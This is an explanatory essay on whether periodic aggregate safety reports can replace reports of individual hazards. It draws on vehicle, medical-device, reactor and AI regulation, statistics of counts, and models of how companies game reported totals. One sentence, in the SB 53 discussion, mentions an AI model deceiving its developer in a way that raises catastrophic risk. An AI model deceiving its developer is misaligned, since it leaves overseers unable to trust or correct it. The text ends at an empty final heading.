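# Periodic aggregate reporting as an alternative to reporting each hazard

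## What periodic aggregate reports are and what they would replace

Periodic aggregate reporting is a form of safety regulation in which companies send a regulator totals on a fixed schedule, usually quarterly or yearly, with little or no detail on individual events. US agencies collect such totals on cars, medical devices and nuclear reactors. California collected yearly figures on self-driving test cars until April 2026. The state now receives periodic summaries of risk from the largest AI developers under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025. The usual alternative is to require companies to report each dangerous event separately, and much of the debate is about whether a regulator that has the totals still needs the separate reports.

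Suppose the brakes on one car model sometimes fail, but so far every car has rolled to a stop without hitting anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects, considered almost this case when it set up early warning reporting, under which vehicle and equipment makers have sent it defect data on a schedule since 2003. The rule that created the system, *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), does not count such a failure as property damage, because only the brake itself needs repair. NHTSA expected to learn of it through consumer complaints and sometimes through warranty claims. Consumers Union, a consumer organisation, objected that the agency might never hear of a harmless failure on a car whose warranty had run out. NHTSA replied that it had left this gap on purpose, so that worn-out parts would not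 dilute the property damage figures.

The brake is a hazard, meaning a condition or event that could cause harm, whether or not it has. Each brake failure that hurts nobody is a near miss. The form of report affects what the regulator learns about either.

### Four forms of report

Under an event duty, the company sends an event report on each failure within a set time after discovering it. The report might give the date, the vehicle, the driver's account and the mechanic's finding. The trigger is the legal test that decides which events the company must report. SB 53 has a narrow trigger. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), AI developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises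 catastrophic risk. If the trigger covered only actual harm, the company would send no reports about the brake until somebody got hurt.

Under quarterly reporting, a company adds each new case to a count. NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a study for Congress, lists 25 components and systems, such as "foundation brake", for which makers of cars and other light vehicles file figures. Makers file for each model, covering the current model year and the nine before it. One component on one model in one model year is a reporting cell, so a model that has sold for ten years fills 250 cells. Each cell takes four counts: property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are accounts of a fault written by the maker's staff, dealers or fleet owners. NHTSA might see that brake complaints on the 2023 model rose from nine to fourteen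 in a quarter, but not whether the pedal sank to the floor or the brakes merely squealed. To judge the rise, it also needs the exposure, the denominator of the complaint rate, so makers report how many vehicles they produced.

Batched event reports keep the fourteen records whole and deliver them together. California moved to this form in 2026 for companies that test self-driving cars. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), tells them to file monthly records of hard braking and of certain system failures, with a separate file of miles travelled to measure exposure. Each braking record gives the location, the type of object the car reacted to and how much speed the car lost, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

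In a narrative summary, the company describes in prose what it examined and how serious it judged the risk. A brake maker could write that it had reviewed recent complaints and found the risk acceptable, and it would not have to give the regulator any numbers. SB 53 uses this form for risks from developers' internal use of their own models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts filings through its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which quotes the requirement to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage.

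The forms also differ in reporting lag, the time from an event, or from the company learning of it, to the regulator receiving data on it. *Early Warning Reporting*, NHTSA's page for filers, lists 3 June 2026 as the deadline for first-quarter counts. If a maker filed that day, the lag was 153 days for a complaint it had received on 1 January and 64 days for one it had received on 31 March. A regulator can set speed and detail separately, though, by asking for full records monthly or only totals weekly, so an objection to slow data is not in itself an objection to aggregate data.

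### Why lawmakers ask for totals

The most obvious reason for aggregate reporting is the volume of reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and most of them concern malfunctions, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Since 2018, makers of eligible devices have been able to replace individual malfunction reports with quarterly summaries. The agency expects the public to benefit too, and FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting (VMSR) Program for Manufacturers* (2024) lists greater transparency among the program's aims. The volume argument was stronger when people had to read every record. In its 2023 study, NHTSA described how carmakers now use machine learning to find safety-related records in data sets too large for manual review.

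A second consideration is cost to companies, which the law required the regulator to weigh in the vehicle case. The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act of 2000, which ordered early warning reporting, bars NHTSA from imposing undue burdens on manufacturers. NHTSA had suggested that vehicle makers leave out property damage claims of $1,000 or less. Carmakers wanted a $2,500 threshold, and some truck makers wanted $5,000. NHTSA then dropped the threshold and asked for every claim, reasoning that this would be cheaper for companies. Many claims name no sum, so a company applying a threshold would have to follow them up and value each one.

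The saving depends on categories simple enough for a clerk to apply. The categories are harder to apply for reactor operators, who voluntarily send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quarterly performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators* puts the work at 215 hours per reactor per quarter. Across 89 reactors, with record-keeping, that came to about $21.7 million a year on 2021 estimates. The industry's trade association told the commission that staff at a plant may have to decide up to a dozen times a year whether an event counts, and that writing a single position paper on the question can take twenty hours. The NRC spends about eight hours a quarter receiving and processing the data. It defends the arrangement on the grounds that the alternative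 is more inspections.

Totals can also include the minor events that precede serious ones, without anyone having to decide which of them matter. NHTSA chose to list components instead of asking for "safety-related" complaints because, in its experience, manufacturers took a narrower view of safety than it did. It also knew that few complaints reached it directly. When it opened an investigation in 1996 into broken harness release buttons on infant car seats, it had four complaints, and the manufacturer turned out to have 328. In a 1998 case about harness buckles, NHTSA had two complaints and the manufacturer had 92. Both investigations led to corrective action.

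Carmakers answered that complaints are subjective and that staff without technical training assign them to components. Volkswagen added that manufacturers would have no chance to rebut the raw numbers. These are fair points about the quality of a count, and the infant seat case doesn't refute them. The two cases show that companies hold far more information than the regulator does, but it is unclear whether a bare total of 328, filed under a broad heading, would have led an investigator to examine the release button.

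The remaining reason is confidentiality, and the rules on it vary by jurisdiction. NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* treats warranty, complaint and field-report data as confidential as a class, so makers need not justify confidentiality for each filing. Similarly, a California Legislature bill analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries. Aggregation can also make publication easier. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated report on critical safety incidents, although the incident reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

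### The main regimes

Most of these regimes mix forms of reporting. Early warning reporting combines counts with individual records of deaths and injuries and copies of some field reports. California's old reports on test cars covered each disengagement, meaning each time a car's self-driving mode ended because the technology failed or safety required it. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they also described where and under what conditions it happened. They were therefore closer to a yearly batch of event reports than to a pure total. The FDA scheme comes closest to plain counting. Under FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, a maker files one summary for each combination of brand, model and problem code, with the number of malfunctions. Outside checking is most explicit for reactors. According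 to NRC's *Performance Indicators*, the commission regularly inspects plants to verify what they submit.

| Regime | What companies count | How often | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA early warning data on vehicles | Damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and field reports, by cell | Quarterly | NHTSA; most counts are confidential | NHTSA screens for outliers; makers keep the underlying records for five years |
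| California DMV disengagement reports (ended April 2026) | Disengagements and test miles | Yearly | The public | Companies reported on themselves; the DMV published the results |
| FDA malfunction summaries on devices | Malfunctions, by brand, model and problem code | Quarterly | The public | The FDA decides which device types qualify |
| NRC reactor performance indicators | Unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures, leakage, drill results and others | Quarterly | The public | NRC inspectors |
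| Cal OES summaries under SB 53 | No required counts; a summary of risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff with a need to know | No duty to review the summaries; a ban on materially false statements |

### Can totals stand in for event reports?

Some regulators hold that periodic aggregate reports can replace individual ones, at least for events that are frequent, minor and already familiar. The FDA bases its programme on the view that another report of a known malfunction adds little beyond raising the count, so reporting the count is enough. The agency limits the programme to device types it chooses, and manufacturers must still report deaths and serious injuries individually. The difficulty is telling which events are familiar, because a new kind of failure may first be reported under an existing problem code and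 look like a known one.

A more common view is that totals can only supplement event reports. On this view, investigators use counts as a screen to decide where to look, then ask for the documents. NHTSA designed early warning reporting this way and kept the power to demand the details behind any count. The NRC reads its indicators alongside its inspectors' findings. SB 53 also requires both event reports and periodic filings, but the event reports cover incidents and the periodic filings cover assessments of risk, so neither serves as a screen for the other.

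The third position is that aggregates are not worth the burden of producing them. NHTSA now holds this view about part of its own system. Its 2023 study rated the counts of complaints and field reports among the least effective and most burdensome filings, and proposed to keep counts only for warranty claims, though the agency's 2026 filing list still includes the others. The California DMV wrote in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Both agencies turned to records of individual events rather than concluding that they needed less information. Industry disagrees with that move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, accepted that some of the counts have little value but warned that NHTSA's new requests for event-level data would significantly increase the burden.

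NHTSA points out that an agency with individual records can add them up at any level it likes, but nobody can recover the records from a total. Batched event reports therefore always provide at least as much information as counts. The case for counts has to rest on cost, volume or confidentiality, or on the chance that companies will count minor events that they would resist documenting one by one.

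Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice, and they do not all test the same claim. Statistical theory can show how large a rise in a cell must be to stand out from chance, and economic theory can predict how a company will behave when it benefits from a low total. Official reviews record which filings investigators used, although an agency that reviews its own programme may also be arguing for more data. Histories of known defects can show whether the counts changed before the harm occurred, but they tend to miss false alarms because they begin from failures. Observational studies can test whether reported rates are related to other measures of safety. The most informative cases for outright replacement are programmes that switched between individual and summary reports, because the same kinds of product appear under both. All three positions depend on the totals being accurate, which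 can be checked against records that the company does not control.

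## What a reported count can and cannot reveal

Even if all companies count honestly, apply the same definitions and file on time, their counts will still rise and fall, because faults appear at irregular times even when the product has not changed. Readers have to judge how large a rise must be before chance is no longer a good explanation.

### Chance variation

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. In this model, a count with mean m has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of √m. A component that averages 100 complaints a quarter therefore has a standard deviation of ten. It will receive between 90 and 110 complaints in about two quarters out of three, and between 80 and 120 in about nineteen out of twenty.

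A rise in brake complaints from 9 in one quarter to 14 in the next is weak evidence that the underlying rate has increased. If the rate had not changed, at least 14 of the 23 total complaints would still fall in the second quarter about one time in five.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies the model to the injury rate that US employers calculate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. If a firm has one recordable injury in that time, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 0.18 to 5.66. A second year with two injuries would double the rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The firm would need about 300 million hours, or a year's work from 150,000 full-time workers, to report a rate of 1.0 with an interval of 0.95 to 1.05.

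If events occur at a constant rate λ throughout a period of length T, a bare total is as informative about that rate as the full list of dates. The probability density for any particular set of n dates is λⁿe^(−λT), which depends on the number of events but not on when they occurred. Twelve failures in a quarter would then be the same evidence about the rate whether they were evenly spaced or bunched together. If the rate jumped halfway through, only the dates would help to show when.

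When a cell mixes failure types, the total also doesn't reveal how many reports there were of each. For example, 400 reports of squealing brakes and 20 of sinking pedals give the same total as 420 reports of squealing brakes. If the two types average a and b reports per quarter, the combined count is again Poisson, with mean a + b, and an analyst can estimate only that sum.

### Broad cells and narrow cells

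A regulator's chance of noticing the sinking pedals depends on the other claims counted in the same cell. If a cell averages 400 claims a quarter with a standard deviation of 20, a defect that adds 20 claims raises the count by one standard deviation. Chance alone produces a rise at least that large in about one quarter out of six. Analysts conventionally set the alarm line three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 460. With the defect, the count would exceed that line in about one quarter out of forty.

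The same 20 claims are easier to detect in a narrower cell that normally collects 25, because fewer other claims are counted with them. The standard deviation there is five, so the defect raises the count by four standard deviations. The alarm line is at 40, and the count will cross it in about three out of every four quarters.

A defect spread across many models can be easier to detect in one broad cell than in several narrow ones. Suppose a supplier's faulty part goes into sixteen models, each with its own cell of 25 expected claims, and adds five claims to each. That is a rise of one standard deviation per cell, too small to stand out from normal variation. If the sixteen cells are pooled, there are 480 claims against an expected 400, a rise of four standard deviations. The best level of detail depends on how the defect is spread, which a regulator has to guess in advance when choosing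 reporting cells.

### False alarms

Narrow cells produce more false alarms because there are more of them. With 25 components, 100 models and ten model years, there are 25,000 cells. If each has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm when nothing is wrong, the regulator should expect about 25 false alarms a quarter. Early warning reporting collects four counts for each cell, so testing every count would produce about 100.

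Twenty-five false alarms a quarter, or about two a week, are manageable if investigators can quickly get the records behind each one. But most alarms may be false. If ten cells held a new defect in the same quarter and the test detected eight, only eight of the 33 alarms would be genuine. Cutting the alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce false alarms to about one a year, but it would also raise the alarm threshold in the 25-claim cell to about 50. The defect that adds 20 claims would then usually go undetected.

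These figures assume that the Poisson model is right, but real counts often vary more than it allows. *Statistical Process Control Charts for Public Health Monitoring* (Schuh and Canham-Chervak, 2014), a report on tracking injuries among US soldiers, calls this overdispersion a common problem in large data sets and warns that it causes many false signals. If the true standard deviation is one and a half times √m, a nominal alarm rate of 0.1% becomes about 2%, and the 25 false alarms become nearly 500.

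An analyst can widen the limits to allow for the extra variation, as the Army report does, but has to estimate that variation from past data. Schuh and Canham-Chervak say the usual minimum is 20 to 25 past figures. That means about six years of quarterly data or two years of monthly data, and a new car model doesn't have that much history. Their chart of quarterly injury rates at Fort Bragg covers 28 quarters and has one point above the limit, in early 2012. Injuries rose across the whole Army in that quarter, and nobody could identify the cause.

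In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues searched the complaints that drivers send to NHTSA, which are public and separate from the makers' counts, for vehicles and components with unusually many complaints. They found 15,490 such episodes between 1996 and 2025, more than 500 a year, which gives some idea of the workload. Half of the episodes involved eight complaints or fewer. For most episodes, the researchers had no way to tell whether there was a real defect. NHTSA's outlier test on its early warning counts has the same problem.

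### How long the regulator waits

The lag from periodic filing depends on the length of the period, T, and the time the company then has to file, d. An event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the period ends T/2 after the event on average, and the mean lag is T/2 + d. The lag is longest, T + d, for an event on the first day. The table shows the lags for several schedules, assuming that companies file on the last permitted day.

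| Schedule | Mean lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly totals (91 days), 30 days to file | About 76 days | 121 days |
| Monthly totals (30 days), 30 days to file | 45 days | 60 days |
| Monthly totals (30 days), 10 days to file | 25 days | 40 days |
| Weekly totals, 7 days to file | About 11 days | 14 days |
| Event report within 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |

Weekly totals would arrive sooner than reports of individual events due within 15 days. For quarterly filers, cutting a day from the filing deadline saves a full day, while cutting a day from the reporting period saves only half a day on average.

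The times in the table are counted from when the company learns of the event, which may be well after it happened. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) explains that, because of such delays, an analyst can count only the events reported so far, so the latest figures are too low. A fall in the most recent quarter may simply mean that some claims have yet to come in.

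A regulator can also receive a count without detecting the problem behind it. Suppose the defect that adds 20 claims a quarter to the 25-claim cell begins halfway through a quarter. It adds about ten claims before the quarter ends, an increase of two standard deviations, which is below the alarm line. The next quarter includes all 20 extra claims, but the regulator receives that total only about 166 days after the defect began. Under a 15-day event duty, the regulator would have received the first case within about two weeks of the company learning of it, as long as the trigger covered failures that caused no harm. One report of a brake failure might not have alarmed anyone either, but investigators would have had five months of further reports to compare it with.

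Monthly totals help less than the table suggests if the analyst looks at each month alone. The 25-claim cell becomes about eight claims a month, with a standard deviation of 2.9, and the defect adds about seven claims, or 2.3 standard deviations. In most months the count would stay below the threshold. To benefit from the faster data, the analyst has to accumulate evidence across months.

### Detecting slow drift

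A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by keeping a running total of the differences between what happened and what the analyst expected. In the simplest version, which *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes for hospital outcomes, the new value is the old value plus the observed result minus the expected one:

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − X₀)

If a cell with an expected count of 25 claims per quarter receives 31, 28, 33, 29 and 31 in five successive quarters, no single count is two standard deviations above 25. But the running total of the excess over 25 climbs from 6 to 9, 17, 21 and 27. When the rate has not changed, this total wanders around zero, so a steady climb is a sign of drift.

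This version has no alarm line. To add one, analysts usually subtract a small allowance at each step, reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen level. This method detects small, persistent changes much sooner. If a defect added five claims a quarter to the 25-claim cell, the count would cross the ordinary three-standard-deviation line about once in 31 quarters, or nearly eight years. A CUSUM with an allowance of 2.5 claims and an alarm level of 25 would detect the defect in about ten quarters with no more false alarms, though two and a half years is still a long delay for a defect such as a bad brake.

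*The Effect of Aggregating Data When Monitoring a Poisson Process* (Schuh, Woodall and Camelio, 2013) compared CUSUM charts built on period totals with charts built on the time between individual events, and found that aggregation could delay detection significantly. *Occupational Safety Surveillance Using a Statistical Monitoring Approach* (2013), a Virginia Tech dissertation that included an industrial company's accident data, also favoured less aggregation. Companies already hold more detailed data than the totals they report. *Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases* (Wu, 2001) presented a method for finding serious faults early in a company's own warranty records and illustrated it with a car database. A maker can therefore look for faults without waiting for the end of the quarter, while the regulator has to wait for the report.

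Since 2007 a unit at Imperial College London has run CUSUM charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust in England (trusts are the local bodies that run hospitals). *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts in nine and a half years, about 90 a year. The unit sets each chart's alarm level at a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over twelve months. Across 122 groups at around 135 trusts, that would produce roughly 16 false alarms a year, so most of the alerts probably reflected some real difference.

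Part of the difference came from how trusts coded their patients. Trusts found coding problems in half of the 154 alerts that England's hospital regulator pursued. They also found care they could improve in 69% of cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients. These are the trusts' own findings. Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without alerts, and a careful review of two dozen case notes might find something to improve at almost any hospital.

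The system is stronger evidence for the value of individual records than for the value of totals, because it starts from patient records, and in 140 of the 154 cases the trust went back to the case notes to explain the alert. It also isn't especially fast, with a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its threshold and a letter reaching the trust.

### Missing exposure and changing mix

Every calculation so far assumes the expected count is known. In practice it depends on exposure, which regulators often measure poorly. If claims rise from 25 to 30 while the number of cars on the road grows by a fifth, the rate has not changed. Production figures, which NHTSA collects, still include cars that owners have scrapped and do not reflect how far people drive the rest. Claims can also fall because warranties have run out.

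Jones and colleagues compare engine complaints about the Honda Accord and the Land Rover Discovery. The Accord looks worse on raw counts, but a best-selling car will collect more complaints even if it is no less reliable. They therefore sensibly compared proportions of complaints, though these are still not rates per car or per mile. The Army's injury rates have a similar weakness, because soldiers on leave are still counted in the denominator. Schuh and Canham-Chervak noticed that the rates fell in the last quarter of most years and suggested that holidays and leave were the reason.

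Even a rate with a good denominator can mislead if the mix of uses changes. Suppose a self-driving system has one fault per million miles on motorways and five per million in cities. With 80% of its miles on motorways, its overall rate is 1.8 per million. If both fault rates then rise by a fifth but the company moves to 95% motorway driving, the overall rate falls by a fifth, to 1.44. A measure such as California's miles per disengagement has this weakness whenever test routes change.

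Analysts can correct for the mix of cases behind a count if they know what that mix was. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that the English hospital charts compare each patient's outcome with a predicted risk of death, based on details such as age, ethnicity and the deprivation of the area where the patient lives. A regulator could do something similar for cars by keeping separate totals for each kind of road. But every split creates more and smaller cells, which produce more false alarms, and splitting corrects only for differences that somebody thought of beforehand.

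### What a zero is worth

A report of no serious events does not prove that a product is safe, but it does allow an upper bound on the event rate, which the rule of three approximates. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for small p gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. For example, a thousand trials with no events are compatible with a true rate of three in a thousand.

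A count of zero gives only weak assurance about rare disasters. If 89 nuclear reactors ran for ten years without core damage, that would be 890 reactor-years, and the upper bound on the accident rate would be about one per 300 reactor-years. Ten years without an accident therefore could not rule out an unacceptable rate of about three accidents a decade across the fleet.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, tells reviewers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives a related example about burglaries. If 99% of residents report no burglaries, that is far better evidence that none occurred than if 10% report none and the rest don't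 respond. A quarterly form that makes a company enter an explicit zero has an advantage here over a duty to report each event, because under that duty a safe company and a negligent one may both send nothing.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance is that companies should not estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. If the effect never appeared in trials, companies instead apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients. This can make the effect look more common than it is, but regulators evidently prefer that to trusting the reports.

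### From minor events to catastrophes

Serious events are too rare for their count to be useful, so a company may count minor ones instead and treat a fall as progress against both. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher who pictured accidents as a triangle, with many minor incidents at the base and a few severe ones at the top. He thought nearly all of them had the same underlying causes. If he was right, a company that reduces minor incidents also reduces severe ones.

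*Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) offers statistical support for Heinrich. It found that accidents in all the occupational groups it examined, including mining, follow a power law, meaning that they become rarer at a regular rate as severity rises. It concluded that small and large accidents have a common origin and that reducing small ones would reduce large ones. The inference is weak because several processes could produce this distribution, and the distribution does not show how preventing small accidents affects large ones.

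SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a British trade magazine, reports that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health used a very large set of mining data and found that ordinary injury measures can predict later levels of fatal events. The article also warns that companies under-report injuries and misclassify their severity. By contrast, Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths in the records of ten construction firms.

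That result needs some caution because deaths are so rare that chance could hide a real link. The report's figure of 3.26 trillion hours worked over 15 years also cannot be right, since it would require each of the ten firms to employ about eleven million people full time. The finding on deaths depends on these data, though the calculations on confidence intervals do not.

According to slides from NEXTOR (2019), a US aviation research centre, accidents and incidents per 100,000 domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds. Among major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996, the correlation between incident rates and the risk of death was −0.10. For serious accidents alone it was −0.34, so leaving out the minor events made the measure worse. The negative correlations may be due to chance, because there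 were few airlines and very few fatal crashes. Even so, a low incident rate was not evidence that an airline was safer.

BP took a fall in personal injuries at its US refineries as a sign that its control of fires, leaks and explosions was acceptable. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the fall in injuries was real, CBS News reported. According to a Department of Energy summary (2007), the injury data created a false sense of confidence. Slips and cuts have different causes from an overfilled tower of fuel, so even an accurate count of them could not show the risk of an explosion.

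If every catastrophe begins with some recognisable minor event, the rate of catastrophes is the rate of those minor events multiplied by the chance that one of them becomes a catastrophe. A count measures only the first factor, and even a long run of harmless events doesn't tighten the bound on the rate of catastrophes. Suppose a company records n minor events in a period T and no catastrophe. The rate of minor events is n/T, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on the chance of escalation. Their product is 3/T, the same bound the company would have had without counting the minor events.

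To estimate the risk of disaster from a count, an analyst needs separate evidence about how likely the events were to escalate, such as tests of the safeguards or a model of how they fail. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes an approach the nuclear industry has tried, in which analysts weight each accident precursor by the probability that it would have led to an accident. There have been few nuclear accidents but hundreds of precursors that matter. A thousand events with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster add up to an expected 0.001 disasters, while a single event with a one-in-a-hundred chance adds 0.01, ten times as much. In a plain total of 1,001, that event counts the same as any other. To weight it correctly, the analyst has to know which safeguards failed and which held, and that information is in the event report.

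## How reporting incentives let companies improve their totals

A company that reports its own totals usually benefits when they are low, because a high count can lead to an investigation, a recall or a lawsuit. The company's own staff also decide how to record most of the events being counted. Gaming means improving the reported figure without improving safety, whether by lawful choices or by misreporting. Economists have modelled how people and firms behave when they control information that others will use to judge them, and these models also suggest which rules would make gaming unprofitable.

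### When a company will report against itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers a firm that has caused harm and must decide whether to report it. If the firm reports, it pays a fine r and is not examined. If it stays silent, the authority examines it with probability p and charges a larger fine s if it finds the harm. A firm that minimises its expected cost will report when r ≤ ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, the expected penalty for harm is unchanged, so firms take as much care as before, but the authority no longer spends money examining firms that report.

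This depends on the authority setting the fines well and on firms knowing the odds of detection. Kaplow and Shavell accept that in practice many firms do not report. The discount for reporting may be too small, or a firm may underestimate the penalty, not know that it has broken a rule, or know that its own chance of detection is unusually low.

For safety data, the main cost of reporting usually comes from the regulator's response. Suppose an honest count would lead to a $50 million recall. If the maker hides the problem, it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, in which case it faces the same recall and a $5 million fine. Hiding the problem then costs $11 million on average, compared with $50 million for reporting it. The fine would have to exceed $200 million for honest reporting to cost less.

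Regulators are probably less likely to notice an omitted complaint when companies report only totals. A driver might tell NHTSA that she complained to the manufacturer about failed brakes. If the agency receives a report on each event, it can look for hers. If it receives only a quarterly count of, say, 99 complaints, it would have to ask for the manufacturer's files to find out whether hers was included.

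Kaplow and Shavell also consider a case with several harmful acts of different severity. Under the best scheme, the regulator most often examines firms that report no harm and never examines those that admit to the worst acts. A regulator checking for honesty should therefore look especially closely at low totals. NHTSA's outlier screen flags high totals, which makes sense for finding defects but makes a company that under-reports less likely to be examined.

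The same analysis also supports reporting totals. If a firm is examined with probability p, an examination costs c and handling a report costs d, then self-reporting saves pc − (1 − p)d for each firm that comes forward. With p at 10%, c at $10,000 and d at $2,000, self-reporting loses $800 per firm. Kaplow and Shavell use this reasoning to explain why drivers don't report their own improper left turns. A single quarterly filing that covers hundreds of minor events would reduce d, and could make it worthwhile to collect information that isn't worth collecting one report at a time.

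### Effort moves to what the regulator measures

A company can also lower a count honestly and still leave its product nearly as dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. How burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on the total attention he gives to all the tasks, so a bonus for a measured task leads him to give less attention to the others. If an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task well.

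With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as effort on it increases. If B₁ is 4, B₂ is 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, then B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂ is −1, so any positive bonus does harm. If the two tasks help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the result is 9, and a strong bonus is worthwhile.

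In the earlier example of 400 complaints about squealing brakes and 20 about sinking pedals, halving the squeals would cut the maker's total by 200, while eliminating the pedal defect would cut it by 20. A maker judged on the total will assign its engineers to the squeal. The conclusion would change if the two repairs did not compete for engineers' time, for example if one better test of brake parts caught both faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is therefore weakest where the same precautions prevent both minor and serious events. BP's refineries, where injuries fell while the risk of explosion did not, look more like a case where the two kinds of safety work compete for resources.

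Penalties for a high count encourage the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, and they also make honest reporting less attractive under Kaplow and Shavell's condition. Penalties for a false count do neither. A regulator therefore has reason to respond mildly to high counts and severely to false ones, although it must still order a recall if the figures show that one is needed.

In the 2000s, the government published star ratings for England's health service based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, give four possible explanations for a met target. Performance may be good everywhere, or good only where it is measured. Managers may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a goal of seeing patients within 48 hours led practices to refuse bookings more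 than 48 hours ahead. Or they may have manipulated the data. Central officials cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right if they don't know how many of their managers are inclined to game the targets.

Bevan and Hood also describe the ratchet effect, seen in Soviet factories, where managers held back output because this year's output would become next year's target. A regulator that sets alarm lines from past counts creates a similar problem. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, a maker that cuts its usual count from 25 to 16 lowers its alarm line from 40 to 28. It would have more room to hide a new defect if it kept its count at 25 by including trivial complaints.

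### Fixed dates and surprise inspections

Companies know when a periodic report is due. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines whether a regulator's inspections should be equally predictable. In its model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and costly effort makes high quality more likely. Customers pay according to the firm's reputation, and each inspection reveals the firm's true quality to everyone. The firm keeps making this effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough, which means that the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) must never fall below a threshold q. Here T is the time to the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate and λ measures how quickly quality can change. The threshold is higher when effort costs more.

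If r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5, inspections on known dates must come at least every 0.69 years, or about every 36 weeks. Random inspections need to average only one a year, which is 31% fewer, because a constant chance of inspection keeps the firm's incentive to work steady. When the firm knows the dates, it has little reason to work just after an inspection and more reason than necessary just before the next.

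Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are better than random ones when the regulator mainly wants information, because a random visit may come when little has changed. When the regulator wants both information and effort, the best policy leaves a firm alone for a while after each inspection and may then switch to random visits. These results assume that the regulator keeps to its plan, that the firm cares more about its reputation than about fines, and that an inspection reveals the truth. A quarterly form filled in by the company may not reveal the truth. The results support auditing the form unpredictably more than they support changing its due date.

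A regulator with a tight budget may be tempted to skip a costly inspection when it expects a good result. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, show that random inspections then lose their advantage, because the firm can't tell whether the regulator skipped an inspection or none was drawn. Predictable inspections work better in this case because everyone notices a missed date. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or publishing records that outsiders can verify.

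In Achim and Knoepfle's model, firms can also report their own violations. A firm that breaks a rule may delay telling the regulator in the hope of fixing the problem before the next inspection, and a lower fine for early disclosure removes that reason to wait. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people, as a warning about relying on a manufacturer's assurances without enough oversight.

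### The case for waiting

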